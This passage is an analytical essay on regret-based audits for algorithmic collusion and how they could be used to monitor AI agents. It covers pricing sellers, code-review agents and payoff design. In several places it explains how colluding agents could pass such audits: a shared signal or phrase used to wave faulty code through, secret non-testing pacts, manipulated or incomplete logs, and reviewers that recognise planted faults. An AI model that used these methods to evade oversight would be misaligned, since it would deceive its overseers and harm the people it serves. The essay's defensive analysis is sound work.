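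In their simulation of two sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2, Hartline and colleagues estimated regret from logs of only a million rounds. Seller 1's estimated regret at its true cost was about 0.012. The researchers compared such estimates with an example threshold of 0.006, leaving out the margin. The sellers chose among 19 prices and explored in 1% of rounds. If the sellers spread that exploration evenly over the prices, the margin at an error rate of 0.05 would have been about 150, although no seller could earn more than 0.95 in a round. With a margin that large, the full test would have failed any seller with these logs, even an honest one. An auditor can get useful estimates of regret from a log of this size, but not the test's guarantee.

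The theory has not improved much since. The 2025 paper lists better data requirements as an open problem, and Hartline's January 2026 review gives the same dependence on k, r and π. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2026) still refers to the 2024 and 2025 papers for the audit.

### The cost of exploring

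The minimum probability π strongly affects the number of rounds needed, so an agent that wants to pass has a reason to explore more. Many good algorithms rarely or never play actions with poor estimated payoffs. Hartline and colleagues describe a simple way to modify them. In each round, the modified agent picks uniformly at random from its k actions with probability kπ and otherwise runs the original algorithm, so every action has at least probability π.

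The original algorithm does not take part in the random rounds, so it must still work when it misses some rounds. Hartline and colleagues call such an algorithm "blackout robust". They prove that any algorithm whose regret vanishes has this property, whether demand follows a fixed distribution or an adversary chooses it.

When the highest price is 1, the modification adds at most kπ to the agent's regret. With ten actions and π = 0.001, the agent acts at random in 1% of rounds and may have up to 0.01 of extra regret, a fifth of the example's threshold of 0.05. Raising π to 0.005 would reduce the sufficient number of rounds from 6.6 × 10¹¹ to 2.7 × 10¹⁰, but the extra regret alone could then reach the threshold, and a higher π could push it above. An agent that chose entirely at random would still need about 80 million rounds.

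An agent that runs for a long time can explore less and less. If the minimum probability falls slightly more slowly than 1/√T, the margin and the average payoff lost to exploring both still shrink to zero.

A seller loses little money by occasionally setting a random price. But with π = 0.001, an agent that reviews code would have to approve at least one in a thousand of the changes it believes to be faulty. Some agents can also take actions that no company would let them try at random, such as deleting a customer's data.

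Exploration is unnecessary if the auditor can find out what the other actions would have earned. Hartline points out that an analyst who knows the outcome of every alternative, as in an auction where all the bids and rules are known, can calculate regret without estimation. A company could sometimes get this information for its own agents. If it has experts establish whether a code change was faulty, it knows the score of both "approve" and "flag" for that change, whichever the reviewer chose.

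If scores lie between 0 and 1, the company could estimate the reviewer's swap regret to within 0.05 with 95% confidence by having experts check about 4,000 randomly chosen changes. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error. For the same two actions with π = 0.001, the formula for inverse-probability weighting gives 1.6 × 10¹⁰ rounds. Expert checks are clearly better where they are possible, but the company then depends on the experts being able to spot the faults that a colluding reviewer would let through.

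### Actions the agent never tries

The 2024 test cannot pass an agent that gives some action zero probability, because nothing in the log shows what that action would have earned. Hartline and colleagues considered this too strict, because a seller may prefer 2.99 to 3.00, avoid the number 13, or know something about demand that rules out certain prices. Their 2025 version of the test lets such sellers pass if they can show that their pessimistic regret, the highest swap regret compatible with the log, is low.

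Pessimism is necessary because markets with different regret can produce the same log. For example, a seller has a cost of 0.1 and can charge 0.5 or 0.6. It always charges 0.5 and sells to half the buyers, for an average profit of 0.20. If nobody would buy at 0.6, the seller has no regret. If the same half of the buyers would pay 0.6, the seller would have earned 0.25 at that price, so its regret is 0.05. The log is identical in both cases, so any fixed method of estimation must give the same answer for both.

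Hartline and colleagues use an argument of this kind to prove that no such method can be accurate in both directions on every log, so an auditor must choose which error to avoid. They require that, given enough data, the estimate not fall below the true regret. Some honest sellers will therefore fail because their logs don't contain enough evidence to clear them. In their view, a seller is responsible for producing enough evidence that it is competitive. Allowing underestimates instead would let a colluding seller pass by never trying the prices that would reveal its regret.

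To calculate pessimistic regret, the auditor assumes that an untried price would have sold as much as the next lower price that the seller might have charged in that round. This is the most it could have sold, because demand doesn't rise when a price goes up. If there was no lower price that the seller might have charged, the auditor assumes that every buyer would have bought.

This second assumption is harsh on the seller. If the seller in the example could also have charged 0.4, the auditor assumes that all buyers would have bought at that price, for a profit of 0.30. This raises the seller's pessimistic regret to 0.10. To lower it, the seller has to try 0.4 often enough to show that cutting its price wouldn't have raised its profit. This requirement is useful in a test of collusion because a colluding seller avoids undercutting.

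Hartline and colleagues also prove that no method that avoids underestimating regret can be more lenient than theirs in the long run. Any such method must give an estimate at least as high as the pessimistic regret, and theirs gives one no higher.

The sufficient number of rounds is the same as before, except that π is now the smallest probability among the actions that the agent might have taken. An action that the agent takes once in a million rounds can therefore make the margin enormous, even though an action that it never takes adds pessimism without changing the margin. Lowering π from one in a thousand to one in a million multiplies the sufficient number of rounds by about a million. This matters for language models because they tend to give even very unlikely outputs some probability.

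Most AI agents' actions also lack the natural order that prices have. An auditor can't use how often "approve" was the right decision to estimate a limit on what "escalate to a human" would have earned. Without other information, the auditor would have to assume that an untried action always earns the maximum payoff, so an agent could pass only if it earned close to the maximum itself.

When a seller chooses its own list of prices, the auditor also has to consider the prices between those on the list. The 2025 test covers them by adding the largest gap in the list to the estimated regret. Ten evenly spaced prices between 0 and 1 leave gaps of about 0.09. With r = 0.05, the limit is 0.10, so this addition alone uses up most of it.

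### When the log lacks probabilities

Many sellers record their prices but not the probabilities from which they drew them. The auditor can then estimate the probability of a price in a given round from how often the seller charged it in nearby rounds. A long window of rounds reduces the effect of chance, but it also blurs real changes in the seller's behaviour. If no probability changes by more than ε from one round to the next, Hartline and colleagues prove that a suitable window keeps every estimate within

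$$\left(4\varepsilon\ln\frac{2Tk}{\alpha}\right)^{1/3}$$

of the true probability, except with probability α.

This bound is too weak for rare actions. With ten actions, a million rounds, changes of at most one in a million per round and α = 0.05, it is about 0.043. An error of 0.043 would be acceptable for an action with probability 0.5, but it is 43 times an exploration probability of 0.001. Because the test divides by the probability, an error that large would ruin the estimate.

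Hartline and colleagues give a number of rounds that is sufficient without logged probabilities. In the ten-price example, this number is more than 10¹¹² for an algorithm whose probabilities change by at most 1/√T per round. The method might work much better in practice, but its guarantee has no practical use here. The auditor would also have to trust that the algorithm changes slowly, because designing a test for this is another open problem. Logging the probabilities when the agent acts is much better.

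### What the auditor has to trust

Logged probabilities help only if the agent drew its actions from them. Suppose a seller's log records a probability of 0.1 for a low price in every round. Half the rounds are busy, and the low price would earn 0.4 in those and nothing in the quiet ones, for an average of 0.2. The seller secretly charges the low price in a fifth of the quiet rounds and in none of the busy ones. It still charges the low price in 10% of all rounds, which matches the log, but because those rounds are all quiet, the auditor estimates that the low price earns nothing and finds no regret from not charging it.

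Hartline and colleagues assume that the draws are genuine and write that a seller could convince a regulator of this with modern cryptography. For example, the agent could commit to its probabilities before each round, and the auditor could then supply the random number that determines the action. The other agents must not learn this number before they act, because a partner that knew when the agent was about to try an alternative could make the alternative fail in that round, and the estimate would again be too low.

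The auditor also has to trust that the log is complete. Inverse-probability weighting makes the estimates for rare actions especially easy to tamper with, because each observation stands for many rounds. In a log of a million rounds, an action with probability 0.001 appears about 1,000 times. Deleting 100 of the rounds in which it earned 1 would lower its estimated average payoff by about 0.1, which equals the limit of 2r in the example. A company that audits its own agent should therefore have a separate system write the log and prevent the agent from editing it.

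Even a genuine and complete log covers only one run of the agent. Hartline and colleagues describe a seller that secretly flips a coin to choose between a collusive algorithm and a competitive one. If the coin selects the competitive algorithm, the log contains no trace of the collusive one, and the seller passes. They prove that no method can reliably estimate an algorithm's regret over all its possible runs from the log of one. They accept that the test covers what the seller did, not what its algorithm might have done. This may be acceptable to a regulator who cares about the prices customers actually paid. A company that runs many instances of the same agent would need a log from each instance it wanted to certify.

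## When only one of the partners is tested

A company that has only its own agent's log can't tell whether the agent's partner also has low swap regret. If the partner doesn't, the two may end up far from equilibrium. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows how high prices can then get in a market with two sellers. One seller runs an algorithm whose swap regret shrinks to zero. The other draws its price from the same random distribution in every round, whatever its rival does. Prices can still end up within a constant factor of a monopolist's, and both sellers profit.

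### High prices with one clean algorithm

In the simplest version of the model, both sellers have no costs and choose among k evenly spaced prices from 1/k to 1. Total demand is 1 at any of these prices. The cheaper seller gets all of it, or the sellers split it if their prices are equal. A monopolist would charge 1. Competing sellers would undercut each other until the price was at most 2/k, the highest price in any Nash or correlated equilibrium. When k is large, the competitive price is therefore close to 0. After each round, each seller sees the distribution from which the other drew its price.

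Suppose Seller 1 runs the learning algorithm, and the chance that Seller 2 charges at least x is a/x for every x between a and 1. Seller 2 then never charges less than a, and it charges exactly 1 with probability a. If Seller 1 charges x, it makes the sale with probability about a/x and earns x × a/x = a on average. Every price between a and 1 is equally good for Seller 1, as the table shows for a = 0.368.

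| Seller 1's price | Chance that Seller 2 charges more | Seller 1's average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.920 | 0.368 |
| 0.60 | 0.613 | 0.368 |
| 0.80 | 0.460 | 0.368 |
| Just below 1 | 0.368 | 0.368 |

Seller 2 can break the tie by charging 1 very slightly more often. Seller 1's best reply is then a price just below 1, and its algorithm will find that price, because an algorithm without regret must play the best reply to a fixed distribution in almost every round. From then on, Seller 2 makes the sale whenever it charges less than 1. It charges a price near x with density a/x², so its average earnings are

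$$\int_a^1 x\cdot\frac{a}{x^2}\,dx=a\ln\frac{1}{a}$$

This is largest at a = 1/e, where both sellers earn 1/e, or about 0.37. The average price the buyer pays is the sum of their earnings, 2/e, or about 0.74. In 37% of rounds, Seller 2 charges 1 and Seller 1 sells at just under 1. In the other 63%, Seller 2 sells at an average price of about 0.58.

No other fixed distribution would earn Seller 2 more. If Seller 1's best reply earns it v, the chance that Seller 2 charges more than x can't exceed v/x, since otherwise Seller 1 would earn more than v by charging x. Seller 2 therefore earns at most v ln(1/v), which is never more than 1/e.

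The calculation treats prices as continuous, but it agrees well with the numerical results of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues for up to 200 possible prices. With k possible prices, each seller earned about (k − 1)/(ek). For 100 prices, that is 0.364 each, so the buyer pays 0.73, compared with at most 0.02 under competition. Every price from 0.36 to 0.98 tied as Seller 1's best reply, and putting slightly more probability on 0.99 made 0.98 the unique best reply. The researchers left a proof that the pattern holds for every k as an open problem.

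### How little the second seller has to do

Seller 2 doesn't need to find the ideal distribution. If it picks any price between 0 and 1 with equal chance, Seller 1 earns x(1 − x) on average by charging x, so it learns to charge 0.50. On average, Seller 1 then earns 0.25, Seller 2 earns 0.125, and the buyer pays 0.375. The paper's first main result is that uniform random pricing earns Seller 2 a constant share of monopoly revenue against any algorithm with no external regret, which includes every algorithm with no swap regret. The proof guarantees a share of only about 0.01, but that share doesn't shrink as k grows and the competitive price approaches 0.

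The second result is that Seller 1 profits too. Suppose Seller 2 earns an average of c per round, using any strategy. To average c, it must have charged at least c/2 in at least a fraction c/2 of the rounds. Seller 1 could have charged c/2 throughout and won at least half the demand in those rounds, earning at least c²/8 per round on average. Since Seller 1 has no external regret, it must have earned at least about that much. So any strategy that earns Seller 2 as much as random pricing would, from crude experiments to exact optimisation, leads to high prices and profits for both sellers.

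Both results also hold in a smoother market, where the cheaper seller gets a larger share of the demand instead of all of it.

The third result is that if Seller 1 runs an algorithm with no swap regret and Seller 2 uses its best fixed distribution, neither could gain an appreciable amount per round by switching to any other algorithm, including one that makes threats. For Seller 1, this is because nothing beats playing the best reply to a fixed distribution in every round. For Seller 2, it follows from a limit on what anyone can gain against an agent with no swap regret.

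The example is harder to dismiss because, in this equilibrium, Seller 1 has no reason to change its algorithm even if it notices that a rival is profiting at its expense. Quanta Magazine reported that Collina and Arunachaleswaran first thought the example irrelevant to real markets, because they were sure Seller 1 would switch, and only later realised that it had no reason to.

### What the two logs contain

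Seller 1's log is clean, and a reader couldn't even tell from it that there is a rival. A shop without competitors would produce the same log if a share a/x of its customers were willing to pay x.

Seller 2's log, by contrast, shows high regret. In the market with 100 prices, Seller 1 settles on 0.98, so Seller 2 could have sold in every round at 0.97. It earned about 0.36 a round, so its regret is about 0.61 a round, far above any reasonable threshold. Hartline and colleagues replied in 2025 that the manipulating seller would therefore fail its own audit.

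The reply is correct, and it is enough for a regulator who can demand a log from every seller, but it doesn't help someone who has only Seller 1's log. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues themselves present their result as evidence that both sellers need low swap regret. Hartline acknowledged to Quanta Magazine that requiring algorithms with low swap regret would not prevent every bad outcome when those algorithms compete with humans.

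Like the tit-for-tat players, Seller 2 could not have earned the extra money that its regret measures. If it had charged 0.97 in every round, Seller 1 would have learned to charge 0.96, and Seller 2 would have earned nothing.

A company could not rely on a weaker assurance about the partner, such as low external regret. *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* (Maiti, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a market like this one, a seller with no swap regret and a seller with no external regret can keep prices within a constant factor of the monopoly price. The paper leaves open whether every algorithm with no swap regret has such a partner.

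Maiti and colleagues also prove that among three or more sellers with equal costs, the price falls to about cost if two of them have no swap regret, whatever the others do. Those two undercut each other, and in this market the seller with the lowest price makes all the sales. An auditor would therefore need logs showing no swap regret from only two sellers, but one seller's log would still not be enough.

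### The limit on what a partner can gain

A clean log does guarantee something about the partner. Suppose one player, the leader, commits in advance to a fixed random rule for choosing its actions, and the other player then chooses its best reply. The most the leader can earn this way is called its Stackelberg value, which is at least what it would earn in any Nash equilibrium. In the pricing game, the Stackelberg value is 1/e.

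Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that a partner can't average more than its Stackelberg value in the long run against an agent with no swap regret, however cleverly it varies its behaviour. The proof sorts the rounds by what the agent did:

1. Take all the rounds in which the agent played some action b, and count how often the partner played each of its own actions in them.
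2. Treat these frequencies as a random rule. Because the agent has no swap regret, b is a best reply to that rule, except for actions that the agent plays in a vanishing share of rounds.
3. A leader could therefore have committed to the same rule and received b in reply. The partner's average payoff in these rounds can't exceed the Stackelberg value.
4. This is true of every action the agent used, so it is true of the whole game.

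The partner loses little by giving up cleverer strategies. Under mild conditions, it can play almost exactly the leader's rule in every round and get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value against any agent with no external regret.

The limit prevents a partner from exploiting how slowly an agent learns. Hartline illustrates this with a game in which the partner chooses Up or Down and the agent chooses Left, Middle or Right. With one small payoff set to 0.1, the payoffs are as follows, with the partner's listed first.

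| | Agent plays Left | Agent plays Middle | Agent plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Partner plays Up** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Partner plays Down** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Suppose the agent always plays whatever would have earned it the most so far, which is roughly how exponential weights behaves. The partner plays Up for the first half of the game, and the agent learns to play Left. The partner then switches to Down. Left soon loses its small lead, and the agent moves to Right rather than Middle, because Middle did so badly in the first half that it needs the whole second half to recover. The partner earns 2 in each of the remaining rounds, so it averages 0.9 over the game, compared with its Stackelberg value of 0. The agent's log shows swap regret of 0.45 a round, because Middle would have earned the agent 1 more whenever it played Right.

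Low swap regret is also necessary for this protection. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that for any algorithm without low swap regret, there is some game in which a partner can do substantially better than its Stackelberg value.

Real agents have some regret left, and Hartline shows that this loosens the limit on what the partner can earn. If the agent's swap regret is r, the partner can earn up to Cr more than its Stackelberg value, where C depends on the game and can be very large. Suppose an agent can take 0.05 for itself in each round or give its partner 1. An agent maximizing its own payoff would take the 0.05, so the partner's Stackelberg value is 0. An agent that always gives its partner 1 has a swap regret of 0.05 and would pass an audit with a threshold of 0.05. An audit with a threshold that looks strict can therefore miss favours that lower the agent's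 payoff slightly but raise its partner's a lot.

The guarantee also covers only games in which both players know the payoffs and move once per round. Hartline notes that low swap regret is not enough to prevent manipulation when players have private information or a round consists of several moves. Many tasks that companies give to AI agents have at least one of these features.

Even where the limit holds exactly, it restricts the partner's gain but not the harm to anyone else. In the pricing game with 100 prices, a seller can earn at most 0.01 a round in a correlated equilibrium, while its Stackelberg value is about 0.36. Seller 2 stays within the limit, but the buyer pays 0.73.

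### Is the first seller colluding?

Everyone in this debate agrees on the prices and on which seller has regret, but they disagree about whether to call the outcome collusion. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues were responding to a standard view in economics that collusion requires a scheme of rewards and punishments, and that high prices without one come from sellers who fail to optimise. In their example, prices are high even though seller 2 can't punish anyone, because it doesn't react to anything, and neither seller could do better with another algorithm. They conclude that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to expand.

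Hartline (2026) rejects that conclusion in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*. He argues that collusion takes at least two willing parties, so a seller must always have some way to avoid it. A seller that faces unchanging demand and learns the best price for it is doing the minimum anyone would ask of a pricing algorithm. If that counted as collusion, he reasons, the seller would have no way to avoid colluding. He considers Seller 1 competitive, Seller 2 not competitive, and the outcome "non-competitive" but not collusive. He also accepts that a regulator may be unable to tell a manipulative Seller 2 from a naive one that has never tried to optimise, and says that regulation must deal with both.

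The two sides measure optimisation differently. Seller 2 gives up 0.61 a round compared with other prices it could have charged, holding the rival's prices fixed, but nothing compared with other algorithms it could have used, holding the rival's algorithm fixed. Hartline regards optimising over algorithms in this way as the behaviour that regulation should curb.

Hartline seems to be right about blame. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) contains an even clearer case, in which a group of sellers all charge 1, threaten each other with a price of 0, and ignore what one other seller does. That seller's best reply is to charge just under 1. It benefits from a cartel it never joined, and punishing it for undercutting the members would be odd.

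But his argument shows only that Seller 1's behaviour is no evidence of collusion. The two owners could still have agreed that one would run a certified algorithm while the other posted random high prices. That would be collusion on anyone's definition, since both owners consented, but Seller 1's log would be the same as if they had never met. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) locates collusion in designers' joint tuning of their algorithms to keep prices high. Evidence of that would have to come from how the owners chose their algorithms, which a log of prices and sales doesn't record.

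A definition based on one agent's behaviour therefore suits a regulator who needs a rule that every firm can follow. An outcome-based definition fits the buyer's complaint better, but no firm could guarantee that it complied, and no auditor could apply it using only one agent's log.

### A partner that someone else runs

The same problem arises outside pricing. Suppose a company's agent receives software modules from a contractor's AI agent and must either accept each one without testing it or test it first. A test costs the company 1 and always catches a fault. Accepting a faulty module costs the company 10. The contractor gains 2 from each faulty module that gets through, because it saved some work, and loses 8 from each one the company catches.

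If the contractor's agent makes 9% of its modules faulty, at random, accepting a module costs the company 0.9 on average and testing it costs 1, so the company's agent does best by accepting everything. It then has no swap regret, whether it worked out the costs for itself or secretly promised the contractor's agent never to test anything as long as faults stayed below 10%. The contractor's agent would fail a regret test, since it could have delivered only faulty modules and earned 2 per module instead of an average of 0.18. The company can't run that test, because it doesn't have the other agent's log and doesn't know what a fault is worth to the contractor.

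The company can still use its own log to put an upper limit on the damage. If more than 10% of the accepted modules were faulty, testing them would have been cheaper, and the agent would have regret. For an agent that accepts everything, swap regret below 0.05 means that fewer than 10.5% of the modules were faulty. This limit holds whatever the two agents have arranged.

The company could do better by making its own agent the leader. If the agent tests a random 21% of modules, the contractor loses an average of 0.10 on each faulty module it delivers, so a self-interested contractor will deliver only sound ones. The company then pays 0.21 per module instead of 0.90. But the tests never find a fault, and replacing them with "accept" would have saved 0.21 per module, so this agent has swap regret of 0.21. An auditor who judged by regret alone would prefer the agent that lets faults through.

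## Coordination that is itself a best response

Two agents can coordinate in every round and each still pass a regret test on its own log. If they follow a well-chosen shared signal, their joint play is a correlated equilibrium, so they will pass even if the auditor has both logs.

### Coordinating through a signal

*Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Aumann, 1974) describes a device that outputs A, B or C with equal probability. Player 1 learns only whether the output was A, and Player 2 learns only whether it was C. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) gives a simpler game in which such a device helps. In this game, called chicken, each player either yields or dares. Player 1's payoff comes first.

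| | Player 2 yields | Player 2 dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Player 1 dares** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose Player 1 dares after A, Player 2 dares after C, and each yields otherwise. If Player 1 learns that the output was A, it knows that Player 2 will yield, so daring earns 7 and yielding would earn 6. If the output was not A, Player 2 is equally likely to yield or dare. Yielding then earns 4 on average, and daring would earn 3.5. Player 2 faces the same choices, so neither player gains by departing from this plan. Each player's average payoff is (6 + 2 + 7) / 3 = 5.

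Without a signal, the players could each yield at random two-thirds of the time. That is also an equilibrium, but both would dare in a ninth of the rounds, and each would average only 4.67. With the signal, each player yields just as often, but they never both dare.

Both logs pass the regret test. Over 300 rounds, Player 1 dared about 100 times, earning 7 each time, and yielded 200 times, earning 4 on average. Replacing either action with the other would not have earned more. The absence of collisions is a trace of the coordination, and two drivers obeying a traffic light would leave the same trace, but the regret calculation doesn't use it.

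The log must record the agent's probabilities after the agent has seen the signal. If it recorded a one-third chance of daring in every round, an auditor using inverse-probability weighting would estimate that daring always earns 7, even in rounds when the partner dared. The auditor would then find a regret of 2 a round that doesn't exist.

Whether this coordination harms anyone depends on who else is affected. If the players were two agents bidding for a seller's goods, with "yield" meaning a low bid and "dare" a high one, the signal would hurt the seller by ensuring that they never both bid high. The agents' logs would look just like the drivers'.

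People follow such signals in the laboratory. *'Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies'* (Forges and Ray, 2024) reviews an experiment with a version of the game of chicken, in which participants followed about 75% of recommendations when following them was an equilibrium and 53% when it wasn't.

The test does detect some coordination through shared signals. In Aumann's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn 1 each, while a lone defector earns 6 and its partner earns nothing. If a coin toss decides who defects in each round, both players average 3, more than the 2 they would earn by always cooperating. But the player who cooperates earns 0 and could have earned 1 by defecting too. Each player cooperates in half the rounds, so each has a swap regret of 0.5 per round. An arrangement passes the test only if no player could earn more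 in the current round by deviating from it.

The main theorem of the 1987 paper shows why the test can't be stricter. Players who start from the same probabilities and make the best use of what they know always play a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium can arise this way. If every agent has zero swap regret, that is therefore evidence that they are making good use of some information, which may include a signal they set up to coordinate.

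### Two reviewers paid to agree

Suppose a company has two AI agents review every code change. It gives each a reward of 1 when their verdicts match and 0 when they don't, hoping that agreement will indicate accuracy. If both approve everything, each earns 1 every time and would have earned 0 by flagging a change, so neither has any swap regret.

The same is true of any rule based on a feature that both reviewers can see. They could approve the changes that arrive in the morning and flag the rest, or approve every change whose description contains a certain phrase. An agent that knew the phrase could get any fault past them, and both reviewers' logs would still show zero regret.

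Honest reviewers would look worse on a regret test. Suppose 5% of changes are faulty and each reviewer judges 90% of them correctly, with independent mistakes. Their verdicts match on 82% of changes, so each earns an average of 0.82 per change. Because faults are rare, most flags are false alarms, and when one reviewer flags a change, the other usually approves it. They both flag the same 5% of changes, and the first flags another 9% that the second approves. The first reviewer would therefore have earned 0.04 more per change by approving everything it flagged, and that difference is its regret. If only 1% of changes were faulty, its regret would be 0.072.

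The problem is the payoffs, which reward agreement when the company wants accuracy. The test can't detect this mismatch because it takes the payoffs as given. A reviewer paired with an honest colleague would learn to stop flagging if it ran a low-regret algorithm on these payoffs.

### Does the argument for permitting correlation cover signals?

Hartline and colleagues permit correlated prices because competent sellers all respond to the same demand, as the weekday hotels do. An auditor can't list everything that sellers might know, so the test allows correlation from any source.

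This argument holds for shared information about demand. A hotel that expects more guests on Tuesday has a reason to raise its price even if its rivals keep theirs fixed, so a rule against using the day of the week would make it worse at pricing. The argument doesn't hold for a signal whose only use is to coordinate. In chicken, learning that the output was A is worth nothing to Player 1 unless Player 2 also acts on the device, so a rule against using the device would only stop the players from coordinating. A reasonable definition of collusion could therefore forbid correlation that relies on such a signal, even though Hartline and colleagues argue that none can forbid correlation in general.

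Such a definition is hard to apply to one log. In the earlier example, two sellers each earn 5 if both charge a high price and 2 if both charge a low one, while a seller who undercuts earns 4 and leaves its rival with 1. If both charge the high price on even dates and the low price on odd dates, each is always best-responding. One seller's log shows only that high prices earn more on even dates and low prices earn more on odd ones, which might also happen if customers had more to spend on even dates.

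A seller that had noticed its rival's pattern without agreeing to anything would also do best to follow it. A test that failed this seller would break the requirement that a firm can always avoid colluding, whatever its competitors do. Permitting the correlation therefore makes sense for a regulator who wants to protect innocent firms, but a pass still isn't evidence that the seller acted independently.

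A company that runs both agents can do more, because it controls what they see. It could remove the time stamps from code changes, or give the two reviewers differently formatted copies, and check whether their verdicts still match as often. This would expose only signals in the features it varied. It is also not always clear which features are irrelevant. Forges and Ray call the distinction between information that bears on payoffs and information that merely correlates actions "fragile". A time stamp, for example, could bear on payoffs because programmers may make more mistakes at night.

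### Settling on the worst equilibrium

When a game has several equilibria, agents pass the test by playing any of them, and agents that can coordinate can choose the one they like best. The two sellers have an equilibrium at the high price, which they both prefer, and another at the low price, which their customers prefer. The sellers may settle on the high price without exchanging messages if each expects the other to choose it.

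Regret can't show that a better equilibrium was available, because the calculation holds the partner's actions fixed. Trying to move to one even increases an agent's regret. A seller that cuts its price while its rival stays high earns 4 instead of 5, so it has a regret of 1 in that round.

In some games, though, even the worst equilibrium is acceptable. In *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions*, Feldman, Lucier and Nisan (2016) studied auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays its bid, and every bidder knows how much each bidder values the item. They proved that in every correlated equilibrium the seller receives at least the second-highest value. If the item sometimes sold for less, one of the two bidders who value it most could gain by replacing all its lowest bids with a slightly higher one.

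Low external regret gives the seller much less protection. Suppose two bidders each value the item at 1. A shared signal draws a price, both bid exactly that price, and a coin toss decides who wins. The chance that the price is at most x is

$$F(x)=\frac{1}{e(1-x)}\quad\text{for } 0\le x\le 1-\frac{1}{e}$$

so the price is 0 in 37% of rounds and never exceeds 0.63. Each bidder earns 1/e, or about 0.37, on average. A bidder that always bid some fixed amount x in this range would win with probability F(x) and earn 1 − x each time, which also averages 1/e. Neither bidder has any external regret, yet the seller receives an average of only 0.26. Feldman and colleagues proved that no coarse correlated equilibrium of such an auction can give the seller a smaller share of the second-highest value.

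Swap regret can detect the arrangement because a bidder who bid slightly more than the signal each time would have won every round instead of half of them, a gain of about 0.37 a round. If both bidders have no swap regret, the price must be 1. An auditor could therefore rule out this kind of bidding ring, but only with both logs and the bidders' true values.

### Choosing payoffs that exclude harmful coordination

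Low swap regret excludes harmful coordination only if every correlated equilibrium is acceptable to the overseer, and the auction meets this condition. Real agents always have some regret, so play that is only close to equilibrium must be acceptable too.

A designer can check this before running any agents. Aumann notes that the correlated equilibria of a game are the solutions to a set of explicit linear inequalities. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can therefore find the equilibrium that is worst for the overseer, with the inequalities loosened to allow for the regret that the auditor will tolerate. For the reviewers paid to agree, it would immediately find the equilibrium in which they approve everything.

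The condition is easiest to meet when the game has only one correlated equilibrium and that one is harmless. Theorists know several kinds of game with a single correlated equilibrium:

- Every agent has one action that is strictly best whatever the others do.
- A single function changes by exactly as much as the payoff of whichever agent changes its action, and that function is strictly concave, so it has only one peak. *Robust Quantitative Comparative Statics for a Multimarket Paradox* (2013) credits this result to Neyman. Forges and Ray mention an earlier special case, a market in which firms with constant unit costs choose quantities and the price falls linearly with total output.

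Players also have no incentive to coordinate in a two-player game where one player's gain is always the other's loss, because every correlated equilibrium gives both the same payoffs as independent optimal play. A monitor scored in direct opposition to the agent it watches therefore gains nothing from a shared signal.

The designer doesn't have to set the payoffs exactly. *Is Having a Unique Equilibrium Robust?* (2009) proves that if a game has a unique correlated equilibrium, so does every game with sufficiently similar payoffs.

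Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, provide a more flexible recipe. Suppose the designer wants each agent i to play a target action $a_i^*$. For every other combination of actions a, the designer adds up what each agent would gain by switching to its target action alone. The target is the only equilibrium if this total is always positive:

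$$\sum_i\big[u_i(a_i^*,a_{-i})-u_i(a)\big]>0\quad\text{for every } a\neq a^*$$

If the agents often played something else, the total of these gains would be positive on average, so at least one agent would have regret. The comparison uses only fixed actions, so low external regret is enough to rule this out. If the designer may first rescale each agent's payoffs, the condition is also necessary for the target to be the only coarse correlated equilibrium.

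This recipe can fix the reviewers' payoffs. Suppose the company plants known faults among the code changes. It still pays both reviewers 1 for matching, but it also pays Reviewer 1 a bonus of 3 for flagging a planted fault. The payoffs for a planted fault are as follows, with Reviewer 1's listed first.

| | Reviewer 2 approves | Reviewer 2 flags |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer 1 approves** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
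| **Reviewer 1 flags** | 3, 0 | 4, 1 |

When both approve, Reviewer 1 would gain 2 by switching to "flag" and Reviewer 2 would lose 1, for a total gain of 1. When only Reviewer 1 approves, it would gain 4 by switching, and when only Reviewer 2 approves, it would gain 1. The total gain is always at least 1, so the only equilibrium is for both to flag. The company achieves this without paying Reviewer 2 for accuracy.

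The same totals limit the damage when the agents have some regret. The two reviewers' regrets must add up to at least the share of planted faults that one or both of them approved. If each has a regret of at most 0.05, the faults that one or both approved make up at most 10% of those planted.

The auditor must calculate regret separately on the planted faults. When faults are rare, replacing every "approve" in the log with "flag" would lose more on the sound changes than it gained on the faulty ones, so two reviewers that approved everything would again have no regret.

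An even safer design rewards each reviewer only for its own correct verdicts, say 1 for flagging a planted fault and 0 for approving it. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg call this an enforcement game. Each agent can secure its target payoff alone, and any other combination of actions lowers the total, so any other arrangement leaves at least one agent with less than it could secure alone. Agents that pursue these payoffs can't sustain such an arrangement even by threatening later punishment. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't have this property, which is why tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation there.

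This design also works with a single log. Approving a planted fault lowers a reviewer's payoff by 1 whatever its partner does, so a reviewer with a regret of 0.05 on the planted faults approved 5% of them. With these payoffs, regret is the reviewer's error rate on planted faults, and the regret test is an ordinary accuracy check. Two reviewers that could recognise the planted faults would pass it while approving all the other faults.

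## Which payoffs the auditor assumes

Every regret figure depends on the payoffs the auditor assigns to the actions. Suppose a seller charges 0.60 and could have sold twice as much at 0.50. If each unit costs 0.10 to make, the lower price would have raised its profit by 60%, so the seller has high regret. If each unit costs 0.40, the lower price would have earned the same profit, so the seller has no regret. The log shows prices and sales but not costs, so the auditor must get the cost from somewhere else or work out which costs fit the seller's behaviour.

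### Values and regrets that fit a log

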